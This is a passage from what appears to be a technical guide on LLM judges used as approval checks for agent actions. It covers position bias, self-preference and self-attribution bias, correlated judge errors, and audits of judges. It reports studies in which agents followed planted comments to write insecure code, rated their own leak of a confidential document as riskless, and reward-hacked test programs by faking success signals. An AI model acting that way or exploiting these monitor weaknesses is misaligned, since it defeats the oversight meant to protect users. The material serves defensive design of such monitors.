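When Claude Opus 4.7 came first and Claude Haiku 4.5 second, the score for the end result was −0.39. With the order reversed, it was 0.35. Half the difference between the two scores, −0.37, measures the gap between the agents. Half their sum, −0.02, measures the effect of order. Across all five aspects, the gap between these agents was 0.37 to 0.51 in size, and the effect of order was at most 0.03. When the researchers compared two sets of runs by the same model, GLM-5.1, the effect of order was at most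 0.04.

These results are encouraging, but they are averages over many tasks. If order helped the first agent on some tasks and the second on others, the effects would cancel out. The judge also received a separate review of each run and was told to treat these reviews as its main evidence, which may have made its verdicts more consistent. Podivilov and colleagues caution that the test doesn't rule out position bias. An approval check that compares raw logs without such reviews could be more sensitive to order.

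### Order matters most in close cases

Brocai and Becker found that most reversals happen when the two options are close in quality. They used 200 school texts that teachers had ranked by how easy they were to understand. GPT-5.4-mini kept its verdict 96% of the time when their order was swapped in the quarter of pairs that the teachers ranked furthest apart, and 66% of the time in the closest quarter. For Gemma-3-12B, the figures were 96% and 57%.

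These reversals do little harm to a ranking. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn comparisons into a ranking, the probability that one text beats another is the logistic function σ(Δ), where Δ is the gap between their scores. Reversing a verdict changes the logarithm of its probability by the size of Δ, so reversing a verdict between texts with similar scores hardly affects the fit. Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict on 22% of pairs and GPT-5.4-nano on 78%, but their final rankings agreed with the teachers' almost equally well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69.

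An approval check gets no such benefit, because it acts on each verdict separately. Suppose one agent removed three of the six orders because an ambiguous note suggested that the customer had cancelled them, while another asked the user first. Many users would prefer the second agent's method, but some would accept either, so a judge's preference could depend on which run it read first. An agent that downloaded the answers would probably lose to an honest one whichever run came first, so blatant cases are a poor test of position bias, as they are of wording. School texts are very different from agent conduct, though, and nobody seems to have measured how reversals vary with the seriousness of an agent's misconduct.

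A reversal is also a sign that the verdict is unreliable. When the judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* gave the same verdict in both orders, that verdict matched the reference answer on 60% to 69% of pairs. When the verdict changed with the order, the first verdict matched on only 47% to 51%, which is about chance.

A judge's apparent doubt doesn't reliably predict whether it will reverse its choice when the order is swapped, so a designer can't safely save compute by running the second comparison only when the judge seems unsure. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict reversals from the judge's stated confidence, the probabilities it gave each answer, its initial choice and the difference in length between the answers. Combining these signals gave an AUROC of 0.51 for Llama 3.1 8B, almost the same as guessing, and at most 0.78 for any judge. Predictions from the model's internal activity did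 better, at 0.62 to 0.85, but a designer can't read that activity in a closed model, so the dependable method for closed judges is to run the comparison in both orders.

### Swapping and averaging

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and average the results. If a judge gives run A a 90% chance of being better when A comes first and a 20% chance when it comes second, A's average score is 55%. Two equally good runs each average 50%, however strongly the judge favors one position.

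A list of several criteria has too many possible orders to try them all. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over a few random orders of the score options works about as well as using a carefully balanced set. Averaging improved agreement with human ratings mainly for judges that were already strongly biased.

Averaging stops position from favoring either run, but it also makes the judge less responsive to real differences between them. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OSCAR*, show why with a model of how a judge chooses:

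p = σ(γ(s_a − s_b) + β_pos + β_len·L + β_fam·F)

- p is the probability that the judge prefers the first option, with a tie counted as half.
- s_a and s_b are the quality scores of the systems that produced the first and second options.
- γ is the judge's sensitivity, or how strongly a difference in quality affects its preference.
- β_pos is the pull of position. A positive value favors the first option and a negative value favors the second.
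- L is the logarithm of the first option's length divided by the second's, measured in standard deviations, and β_len is the pull of length.
- F is 1 if only the first option comes from the judge's own model family, −1 if only the second does, and 0 otherwise. β_fam is the strength of that pull.

Each judge has its own γ and its own three β values.

To isolate position, suppose that L and F are both zero. Let x be run A's advantage in quality, and write β for β_pos. The judge prefers A with probability σ(γx + β) when A comes first and σ(γx − β) when it comes second. The average is

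m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]

Now let D be the probability that the judge picks the first of two equally good runs, minus the probability that it picks the second:

D = σ(β) − σ(−β) = 2σ(β) − 1 = tanh(β/2)

D is 0 for a judge with no position bias and 1 for a judge that always picks the first run.

The next step is to find how fast the average rises as A gets better. The slope of the logistic function is σ(1 − σ), which has the same value at β and −β. Near x = 0, both halves of the average therefore rise at the same rate, and the slope of m is γσ(β)(1 − σ(β)). By the definition of D, σ(β) is (1 + D)/2 and 1 − σ(β) is (1 − D)/2. Multiplying them gives

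m′(0) = γ(1 − D²)/4

Without position bias, the slope would be γ/4. So for runs of nearly equal quality, the judge's sensitivity after averaging is 1 − D² times what it would be without the bias.

### A judge that picks the first run 90% of the time

If a judge picks the first of two equally good runs 90% of the time, then D = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and 1 − D² = 0.36. The averaged score is 36% as sensitive to quality as it would be if the judge had no position bias.

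This is because the judge usually picks whichever run is shown first. When it does so in both orders, the two verdicts cancel out, so only the remaining pairs can help show which run is better.

For example, if γ = 1 and A is better by x = 0.5, an unbiased judge would prefer A 62% of the time. The biased judge prefers A 94% of the time when it comes first and 15% when it comes second, for an average of 55%.

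This matters if the check has a fixed threshold. Suppose it rejects a run whenever an honest solution's averaged score against it is at least 60%. An unbiased judge gives that score once the honest solution is better by 0.41, but the biased judge gives it only once the gap reaches 1.03. The check would approve runs up to about two and a half times as far below the honest solution, even though it balanced the order perfectly.

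The same arithmetic applies to a judge that reads one run and answers yes or no. Huang's formula for the effect of wording, p = σ((θ ± m)/s), has the same form, with γ = 1/s and β = m/s. In the earlier example, m was 0.3 and s was 0.2, so β is 1.5 and D is 0.64. Averaging the two wordings would leave about 60% of that judge's sensitivity in borderline cases.

### How much real judges lose

Liu and colleagues tested the prediction on published verdicts from 18 judges. They estimated each judge's position bias on one set of questions, then measured its sensitivity on another set, with and without a correction for position. The comparison leaves out three judges whose sensitivity was zero in at least one of these estimates. For the other 15, the loss of sensitivity closely followed 1 − D², with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the predicted and observed ratios.

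Most of these judges lost little sensitivity from swapping and averaging. The median judge kept 93%, but gemma-3n-E4B kept 71% and Llama-4-Scout only 54%. The position effects estimated in *BayesJudge* suggest a similarly wide range. If they are on the same scale as β_pos, DeepSeek-V4-Flash (−0.11) would keep almost all of its sensitivity, GPT-4o-mini (−0.57) about 92%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 (−2.35) about 32%.

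OSCAR corrects for this by recording which option was shown first and estimating β_pos together with everything else. On four datasets, adding the position term reduced the error (log loss) in predicting new verdicts by 14% to 23%. It also changed the top-ranked model on MT-Bench from an early Claude model to GPT-4, which matched the ranking from human votes.

The correction can also keep a useful judge from being discarded. On one dataset, Mixtral-8x7B ranked 19th of 20 judges by sensitivity before the correction and 15th after it. But some judges are insensitive. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B picked the first answer in more than 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, and its estimated sensitivity in the test on separate questions was zero even with the correction.

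A designer could use OSCAR to decide how much to trust a judge's comparisons, but OSCAR needs many verdicts and, like the regression for length, can't identify which verdicts are wrong. It also gives each judge a single position effect, but GPT-5.4-mini favored the first text on one task and the second text on another. An estimate from one kind of agent task may therefore not apply to another.

### When a verdict reverses

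If the judge prefers a different run after a swap, the check can either average the two verdicts or report the case as unresolved.

Park and colleagues average the results from the two orders. If swapping the order reverses a judge's preference, they count the pair as a tie, worth half a win to each side. That is reasonable for their purpose of ranking four models using many comparisons. Although swapping changed 12% to 20% of the preferences, all four judges ranked both GPT models above both Claude models.

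*What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) separately reports pairs for which the judge has no consistent preference across the two orders. The researchers argue that averaging the results would hide the fact that the judge couldn't decide. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared 1,200 pairs of research proposals in both orders. In 250 of them, it either changed its preference or called at least one comparison a tie. A second judge had 220 such cases. In one case, one proposal had a simpler experiment and the other had a firmer basis in earlier research, and the judge's preference changed with their order.

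The choice of policy made no difference to the ranking. When Wang and colleagues counted all 250 cases as ties, the four models stayed in the same order. Even when they assigned the cases in the way most likely to change the ranking, the top two models stayed above the bottom two.

The choice matters more for an approval check, because the action must be either allowed or blocked. Suppose the judge approves a run when "approve" comes first in the list of answers and refuses it when "refuse" does. Its average approval rate is one half. A rule that approves at one half or above will pass every such case, while one that requires more than half will reject them all. The judge's answers favor neither outcome, so averaging only hides a default that the designer may not have chosen deliberately.

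It is better to treat the case as unresolved and send it to a person, at least when the action is hard to undo. For minor actions, the check could block the action and let the agent retry, as auto mode does.

If 3% of verdicts reverse, a person would review 30 cases in every 1,000, and if 20% reverse, 200 cases. Ordinary agent runs may produce fewer reversals than these studies found, since most runs are plainly acceptable. But if reviewers get many cases, they may start approving without reading, as users did with Claude Code's permission prompts. Qwen3.5 reversed 60.9% of its verdicts on edited images, so keeping only the stable ones would leave at most 39%. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that this rule filters out the instability without resolving it. A designer with such a judge should replace it before hiring more reviewers.

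A judge can give the same verdict in both orders and still be wrong. When the small judges in Shaik and colleagues' study did so, they disagreed with the reference answer 31% to 40% of the time. Wang and colleagues had three people review 60 pairs on which their judge gave the same verdict in both orders. The reviewers reached a clear majority on 39 pairs, and the judge agreed with them on 34 of those. The reviewers had no clear preference on the other 21. Some borderline cases will therefore pass the swap test, so a person should also review a sample of the runs on which the judge gave the same answer twice.

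## Choosing a judge that did not do the work

If a judge favors the model that produced one of two runs, swapping their order won't reveal the bias, because the judge will favor that model in both orders. Approval checks are at risk of this bias because the easiest way to build one is to use the agent's own model as the judge.

Researchers have measured this favoritism in three forms. A judge shows self-preference when it picks its own text over an equally good text by someone else. It shows family preference when it favors text from related models, as can happen when one Claude model judges another. It shows self-attribution bias when it rates an action more favorably because the conversation presents the action as its own. If a user asks the agent from the six-order run "was it all right to remove those three orders?", self-attribution bias could affect the answer even though the agent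 isn't comparing its work with anyone else's.

### Does a judge recognize its own writing?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested whether models prefer their own text because they recognize it. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 summarized news articles. Each model then read pairs of summaries and answered, in separate prompts, which one was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models 73.5% of the time.

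To test the link, the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own writing. Training on up to 500 labeled examples raised the models' accuracy above 90%. The better a trained version recognized its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

The judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training, which suggests that training hadn't improved the summaries. To check whether training had changed the models in some unrelated way, the researchers trained other versions to compare texts by length, vowel count or readability, and these followed the same trend. When they swapped the labels saying who had written each summary, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favored the summary wrongly labeled as their own on one set of articles, but the labels had no clear effect on the other set. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes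 the preference.

### When the judge's own answer is better

A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested this with mathematics, factual questions and programming, where answers can be checked. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models.

In mathematics, when only one answer was correct and Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own, it was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer was the wrong one, it still preferred that answer 86% of the time. Both figures can be true if Qwen usually has the correct answer. Suppose it does in 96 of 100 cases where only one answer is correct. If it picks its own answer in all 96 and in three of the other four, 97% of its votes for itself are correct. A judge that always voted for itself would score 96%, so a high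 score is weak evidence that a judge can spot its own mistakes.

A model that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to recognize the right solution, so a vote for its own wrong answer doesn't prove favoritism. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and asked the judge to compare again. On one set of factual questions, Llama 3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers an average 65% probability of being better than the alternative, compared with 42% for other models' wrong answers. Only the 23-point difference depended on whose answer it was.

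Across 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded what the judges showed toward other models' mistakes. This is reassuring about favoritism, but a wrong approval is just as bad for the user when it comes from confusion. The finding matters mainly for choosing a remedy, because hiding the author's identity can't help a judge that doesn't know the answer, while better evidence or a more capable judge might.

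Both studies used comparisons, but an approval check judges a single case. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges decided whether one output met each of several yes-or-no criteria. GPT-5 marked code that failed a test as passing about 20 times as often when it had written the code itself as when unrelated models had. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the ratio was 1.8.

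GPT-5's mistakes may simply be harder to see. When Pombal and colleagues compared only outputs that were about equally hard to judge, GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty bands and zero in the easiest. On simple instructions such as "use no commas", most judges had ratios close to 1. In medical conversations, self-preference was stronger for criteria that described faults than for those that described merits. Many questions in an approval check are about faults, such as "did the agent drop anything the user asked for?"

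### Favoring the family

Using a close relative of the agent's model as the judge removes only part of the problem. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four families of open models compare answers from those families, though no judge saw its own answers. The table shows the average share of support each family's answers received, counting a tie as half.

| Family that wrote the answer | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
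|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% |

The Yi judge looks fair at first, since it gave its own family just under half of its support. But the other judges gave Yi's answers only 42.1%, so the Yi judge was generous to weak work. Awuni and colleagues represent the support that judge j gives family c as

P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

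Here b_c is the general strength of the family's answers, and γ_jc is the extra support from this particular judge. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others mixes the two. Comparing different judges' support for the same family cancels b_c and leaves only the favoritism, which came to between 3.4 and 8.4 percentage points. (The family term in OSCAR's formula likewise separates favoritism from quality.)

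Familiarity may explain part of this effect. For a judge, each word or word fragment was about twice as predictable in its own family's answers as in other families' answers. Accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%, although that doesn't show that predictability caused the effect.

Judges have also favored agents from their own model family. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four judges scored agents that handled customer complaints, and each was most generous to its own family. The effect was smallest for GPT-5. *GAUGE* (2026) compared a Claude Opus 4.8 judge with a GPT-5.5 judge. The Claude judge gave higher scores to Claude agents, and its margin over the GPT judge was 0.75 points larger for Claude agents than for other agents, on a seven-point scale. This difference doesn't show whether the Claude judge was too generous to Claude agents or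 the GPT judge was too harsh on them.

The two judges still ranked the agents almost identically, but an approval check depends on the score itself. If the passing score is 5, an extra 0.75 points turns a 4.5 into an approval.

### Judging an action in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, kept the action fixed and changed where the judge saw it. They tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families and their open relatives, under three conditions:

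- **Same turn.** The model produces the action and rates it in a single response.
- **Previous turn.** The action appears as the model's last message, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Fresh context.** A new conversation begins, and the user presents the action for rating.

In one experiment, models tried to fix real software bugs and rated how likely their patches were to be correct. The projects' own tests determined whether each patch worked. When GPT-5 rated its patches in a fresh context, it rated a failing patch above a working one in 1 of every 100 pairs (an AUROC of 0.99). This rose to 8 of every 100 when the patch was in the previous turn (0.92) and 11 when it was in the same turn (0.89). Its ratings rose more for failing patches, which the check is meant to catch, than for working ones.

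In another experiment, Khullar and colleagues planted fake maintainer comments in software projects to request insecure code, such as an unsafe way of running commands. They kept the patches in which the model had complied, then asked it whether to approve them. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the conversation presented the patch as the model's own work.

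In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. The bias appeared in every model tested, though not in every task.

### Why a label has less effect than a conversation

Khullar and colleagues also showed judges the patch in a fresh context and said either that the judge had written it, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Each model's average ratings across these three conditions usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale. The large shifts came when the patch appeared in the model's own turn.

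The researchers suggest that producing an action works like a commitment. Developers train models to behave as coherent agents, and a model that has just taken an action may stay coherent by defending it. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation doesn't recreate that history. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has yet shown what happens inside the model.

Labels can still affect a judge's scores. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose ingredients for a story from a list of 200 and rate the selections. Calling a selection "your own" instead of the work of "another language model" raised its average score from about 4.5 to 4.9 out of 7, regardless of who had made it. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and excluded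 two judges that gave one of two neighboring scores in at least 81% of their ratings on each criterion.

The two results are closer than they look, because Chae and colleagues' shift is about 7% of their scale and half a point is 5% of Khullar and colleagues' scale. Story ingredients also have no right answer, so a label may influence their scores more. An approval check rarely needs to name the author, so a designer can leave the label out.

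More reasoning did not consistently shrink the bias either when Khullar and colleagues varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned before rating insecure code. The extra reasoning still happens in the conversation that contains the action, so it probably starts from the same commitment. Chen and colleagues found that reasoning made judges less likely to vote for their own wrong answers, but Roytburg and colleagues got mixed results after subtracting the votes for other models' wrong answers. Reasoning may help a judge solve the problem without making it less biased toward its own answers.

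### Why tests on stored examples look too good

Developers often test a judge on a fixed set of old cases, usually written by other models or by people. Such a test can miss self-attribution bias even if it copies the format of the real check exactly. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, each placed in Claude's own turn, its AUROC stayed at 0.99. A developer who relied on that result would expect nearly perfect ratings from an agent reviewing itself, but GPT-5 reached only 0.89 or 0.92 on its own work.

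Khullar and colleagues had the models rate one another's patches and found the inflated ratings mainly when a model rated its own. The format alone can't explain the bias, because it would have raised the ratings of all patches.

The error also affects the choice of a passing score. Suppose bad patches in the stored collection average 3 out of 10 and good ones average 8, so the developer sets the passing score at 5. If the agent then rates its own bad patches at 6, the check approves them.

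A better test has the agent act and then rate each action twice, once in the same conversation and once in a fresh one. Because the action is identical, the average difference between the two ratings measures the bias, and nobody has to decide which actions were good. Stored cases can reveal some of the bias, as a set of 200 computer-use scenarios did in this study, but finding none on them is only weak evidence that the judge is unbiased.

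The experiments used short tasks, so the size of the bias in a session with hundreds of steps is unknown.

### Starting a fresh conversation

The simplest remedy for self-attribution bias is to copy the action and the evidence into a new conversation. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way, since its classifier is a Claude model that reads Claude's actions in a separate prompt. The judge then has to process the material again, whereas a follow-up question in the original conversation can reuse the agent's earlier computation.

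A fresh context doesn't give the model any new knowledge. Song (*When Does a Second Model Help?*, 2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6 and had Claude look for them. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines how many of the errors a review finds with how many of its findings are real. A review in a new session scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than one in the original session, which could be due to chance. Planted errors may understate the benefit of a new session, because the model did not make them while doing the task. The records of the Claude reviews are also incomplete, and Song excluded one run whose origin was uncertain.

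In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) found a more serious limit. They asked models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished code was correct, without saying who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. Agents in this study submitted code once it had passed their own tests, so the remaining errors may have been the ones models find hardest to see.

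Outside evidence helped more. Agents that worked through 20 programming requests in a row ended with fully working code in 51% of attempts. That rose to 59% when they learned only that something was wrong each time they failed a hidden test, and had one chance to fix it.

### Using a different family

When reviewing a single run, a judge from a different model family than the agent avoids the bias toward its own family. It may also notice different problems. In Song's experiment, two fresh reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the planted errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not find significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from mixing models. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

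A second review is also less useful when the model that did the work has already checked it carefully. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) found that self-review had opposite outcomes for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. GPT-5.5 seemed to leave more errors for a reviewer to catch. Claude spent more than twice as long on each task, probably checking as it went, so a second review by the same model added little.

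### Strong judges share mistakes

Judges from different companies can still be wrong about the same cases. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this on pairs of chatbot answers for which the better answer was known. They express the result as an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. If ρ is 0, the panel counts as n judges, and if ρ is 1, it counts as one.

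| Panel | Average accuracy of each judge | Error correlation | Effective number of judges | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| Five small open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| All six large models plus the five small ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Choosing models from three companies instead of one did not make their errors more independent here. Among the six large models, errors were about as correlated between companies (0.42) as within Google's Gemini family (0.40). An older study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), did find more shared errors among models from the same developer, but also among accurate models. Changing the type of judge may not make errors independent either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*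 (2026) found correlated errors between language models and a cheaper, faster kind of judge.

For two judges that are each wrong with probability e, the probability that both are wrong is e² + ρe(1 − e), where ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each is right 92% of the time and ρ is 0.56, they are both wrong in 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. So when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time.

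A small open model shares far fewer errors with the large ones (a correlation of 0.07), but it makes many more of its own. Suppose an approval check sends every disagreement between two judges to a person. At these accuracies, adding a second large model would expose about 40% of the first one's mistakes and send 6.5% of cases to a person. Adding a small open model instead would expose about 55% of them but send 35% of cases to a person, most of which the large model had judged correctly. These figures come from chatbot answers, so they may differ for agent runs.

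A mixed panel can also reduce favoritism. Pombal and colleagues combined judges from five model families by majority vote, which lowered self-preference but did not eliminate it. One of the five votes still came from the same family as the model being judged, so a designer who knows which model did the work should leave its family off the panel. But greater independence didn't always make the panel more accurate. The 11-judge panel did slightly worse than the three large models in the table, but better on a second dataset about the safety of answers, at 71.3% against 68.0%. Designers therefore need to compare panels on cases like the ones the panels will judge.

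## Testing the judge before relying on it

Comparing judges or panels takes a set of agent runs for which the designer already knows the right verdict. With such a set, a designer can audit a judge in five steps:

1. Collect runs that the judge should approve and runs that it should refuse.
2. Have the judge assess each run several times with nothing changed. The share of verdicts that change is the repeat flip rate.
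3. Make edits that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the account of a run, and have the judge assess the runs again. The share of verdicts that change is the invariant flip rate.
4. Make edits that should matter, such as deleting the user's permission for an action, and count how often the verdict changes in the right direction.
5. Set a rule for runs on which the judge's verdict is unstable.

Repetition comes before the edits because it supplies the baseline for them, as it did in the studies of rewording.

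### Runs with known answers

If about 2% of real runs involve serious misconduct, someone would have to read some 3,000 runs to find 60 cases, so it is faster to make them. KC takes a correct run and damages it, for instance by passing a wrong value to a tool or calling a tool that doesn't exist. Because the original is known to be correct, nobody has to label either version. For an approval check, the damage must be something the user would object to, and a mistyped value usually isn't. A better edit would delete the message in which the user agreed to drop three orders.

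The judge also has to assess the undamaged originals. Mohammadi's support-desk judge flagged many correct runs when it read only the request and the final reply. Mohammadi subtracts the judge's flag rate on the originals from its flag rate on the faulty copies. That judge flagged 84% of the faults that spoiled the outcome and 45% of those that didn't, but the subtraction reduced these figures to 39 and 5 percentage points.

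A strict scoring program can also supply labels. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, studied coding agents that had learned to fool a test program, for example by ending it with a success signal before any test could fail. They labeled a submission a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter program that the trick couldn't fool. They needed all three conditions because a trick may sit in the code without running, and the strict program may fail legitimate code for unrelated reasons.

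Judges then decided which submissions to release. Most approved more hacks when told that the submission had passed the ordinary tests. An audit can make the same comparison, with and without the test result, because passing the tests does not make a visible hack more acceptable. Even the judges that approved almost no hacks rejected some genuine solutions.

### An audit with MAWILE

*MAWILE* (Hassell, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates most of this procedure. The user supplies a judge and some sample items. One language model proposes a set of edits, another writes them and a third checks them. The tool then reruns the judge on the edited items.

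The tool can edit the judge's instructions, its rubric, the task given to the agent, or the agent's output. Its catalog has 16 edits that should not change the verdict, such as rewording the instructions, reordering the rubric's criteria, adding typos, or changing the tone of an answer. Seven others should make the verdict worse, such as cutting off the end of an answer, adding an unsupported claim, or adding a requirement to the task that the existing answer doesn't meet.

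In the worked example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 250 chatbot conversations from 1 to 10. The planning model chose nine harmless edits and five damaging ones. It left out changes of length because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer could deserve a higher score. The audit ignored score changes of a single point, but reordering the rubric's criteria still flipped 15.9% of verdicts, while repeating the test unchanged flipped 4.0%. One conversation's average score fell from 9.5 to 2.0. The judge missed every answer that broke a required format, though it did better at catching unmet requirements.

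Hassell and colleagues ran the same kind of audit on three judges and three tasks. The ranges in the table cover two versions of each audit, in which different models wrote the edits.

| Task | Judge | Accuracy | Changed by repeating | Changed by harmless edits | Damage noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score a conversation from 1 to 10 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 59% | 4.0–5.3% | 11.7–12.2% | 65–69% |
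| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54–56% | 2.3–3.2% | 5.7–6.0% | 63–65% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 50–51% | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47–53% |
| Pick the better of two search answers | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64–66% | 1.6–2.6% | 8.1–8.6% | Not tested |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58–62% | 5.2–5.3% | 10.5% | Not tested |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 0.3–0.4% | 13.8–16.0% | Not tested |
| Mark school mathematics right or wrong | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
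| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| | Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

The audit doesn't test damage on pairs, because making one answer worse doesn't establish that it should now lose to the other.

### Steady or accurate, but not robust

On the search answers, Gemma gave nearly identical verdicts when given the same text again, but harmless edits flipped about one verdict in seven. A designer who had only repeated the questions would have thought Gemma the most reliable of the three judges. Repetition doesn't change the wording or the order, so it can't show how they affect the verdicts.

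Accuracy can also be misleading. DeepSeek was the most accurate judge of conversations, but harmless edits reversed more than four times as many of its verdicts as Gemma's. On mathematics, Gemma was right about 90% of the time but detected only a tenth of the damage. Some of the damage may not have made an answer wrong, but the other judges detected at least four times as much as Gemma did.

A judge that approves everything has repeat and invariant flip rates of zero, and if 2% of runs involve serious misconduct, it judges 98% of runs correctly. Only edits that should change its verdict would reveal the problem. Similar insensitivity to what it reads may partly explain Gemma's low flip rates on conversations, where it also detected the least damage.

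Comparing accuracy before and after an edit can also hide flipped verdicts. *perturber* (2026) describes an edit that swaps commonly confused words. It changed about fifty of each tested model's answers but left accuracy almost the same, because it made some correct answers wrong and accidentally corrected others. An audit therefore has to compare verdicts run by run.

When an edit should affect the judge's verdict, a test needs to check whether the verdict changed in the right direction. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of how judges apply rubrics, used 493 pairs of replies in which one was written to meet a criterion and the other to violate it. The judge's verdict changed in the right direction in 37.7% of pairs and in the wrong direction in 17.8%, so counting every change as a success would have given a success rate of 56%.

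### Checking the edits

A flipped verdict is evidence of bias only if the edit was harmless. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* points out that many earlier audits assumed their edits were harmless, or checked only a small sample by hand. It is easy to change the meaning by mistake. For example, changing "removed three orders" to "set three orders aside" suggests that the agent meant to come back to them, and a judge could reasonably be more lenient.

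Models that check edits also make mistakes. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) tested two such models on 529 edited restaurant reviews that people had already labeled, and kept an edit only if both models accepted it. Together they rejected 84% of the failed edits, which raised the share of sound edits from 83% to 94%. They also rejected half of the edits that people had labeled correct, though sometimes for faults the labels didn't cover. That loss is tolerable when a model can easily write replacements. It would still be worthwhile for a person to read the remaining edits, since 6% of them were wrong.

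The model that writes the edits can affect the results even when the edits pass the check. When Hassell and colleagues switched that model, the invariant flip rate changed by an average of 0.5 percentage points, but the share of damage that judges detected changed by 7.5. GPT-5.6 Luna detected 41% of the damage one editing model did to mathematics answers and 55% of the damage the other did. The detection rate depends partly on how obvious the damage is, so two judges' rates are comparable only if both were tested on the same edits.

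### Deciding which verdicts to trust

Flip rates describe a judge's behavior over many runs, but an approval check has to act on one run at a time. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, estimate how risky it is to accept a panel's verdict on a single item. Several judges choose between two answers, first under ordinary conditions and then, where the data allow, with the answers swapped or the rubric changed. The method describes their responses as

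logit(p) = a_j q_i + b_j + δ_c + κ_jc + noise

- p is the probability that judge j gives to the first answer being better on item i under condition c, and logit(p) is the logarithm of p/(1 − p).
- q_i is the strength of the panel's shared preference on that item, and a_j is how strongly judge j follows it.
- b_j is judge j's general lean toward one of the answers.
- δ_c is the shift that a change of conditions causes across the whole panel, and κ_jc is the additional shift in judge j.

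The method predicts each judge's response from those of the other judges, and then looks for three warning signs. The panel may not clearly favor either answer (U). A judge may be unsure, or give a probability that doesn't match the prediction (C). Or the probabilities may depend heavily on the conditions (S). Each sign becomes a percentile z, which shows how unusual the item is among a set of reference items that nobody has had to label. The risk score is

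risk = 1 − [(1 − z_U)(1 − z_C)(1 − z_S)]^(1/3)

For example, one item had percentiles of 0.841, 0.778 and 0.754. Subtracting each from 1 and multiplying the results gives 0.0087. The cube root of that is 0.206, and subtracting it from 1 gives a risk of 0.79. The panel's majority was wrong on this item.

The risk score can also catch some errors that voting misses. On one pair of chatbot answers, every judge picked the wrong one. But swapping the order of the answers changed the judges' probabilities about as much as it did on any reference item, so the risk score was 0.97.

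Across five datasets and five ways of combining votes, accepting only the safest 80% of verdicts raised accuracy by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and accepting only the safest half raised it by 12.2. The gain over simpler methods was smaller. When the new score picked the safest half, 14.7% of the accepted verdicts were wrong, compared with 17.4% for the best simpler method. On the hardest dataset, 24% of the verdicts in the safest half were still wrong. The method needs several judges and access to the probabilities behind their answers, which some providers don't reveal.

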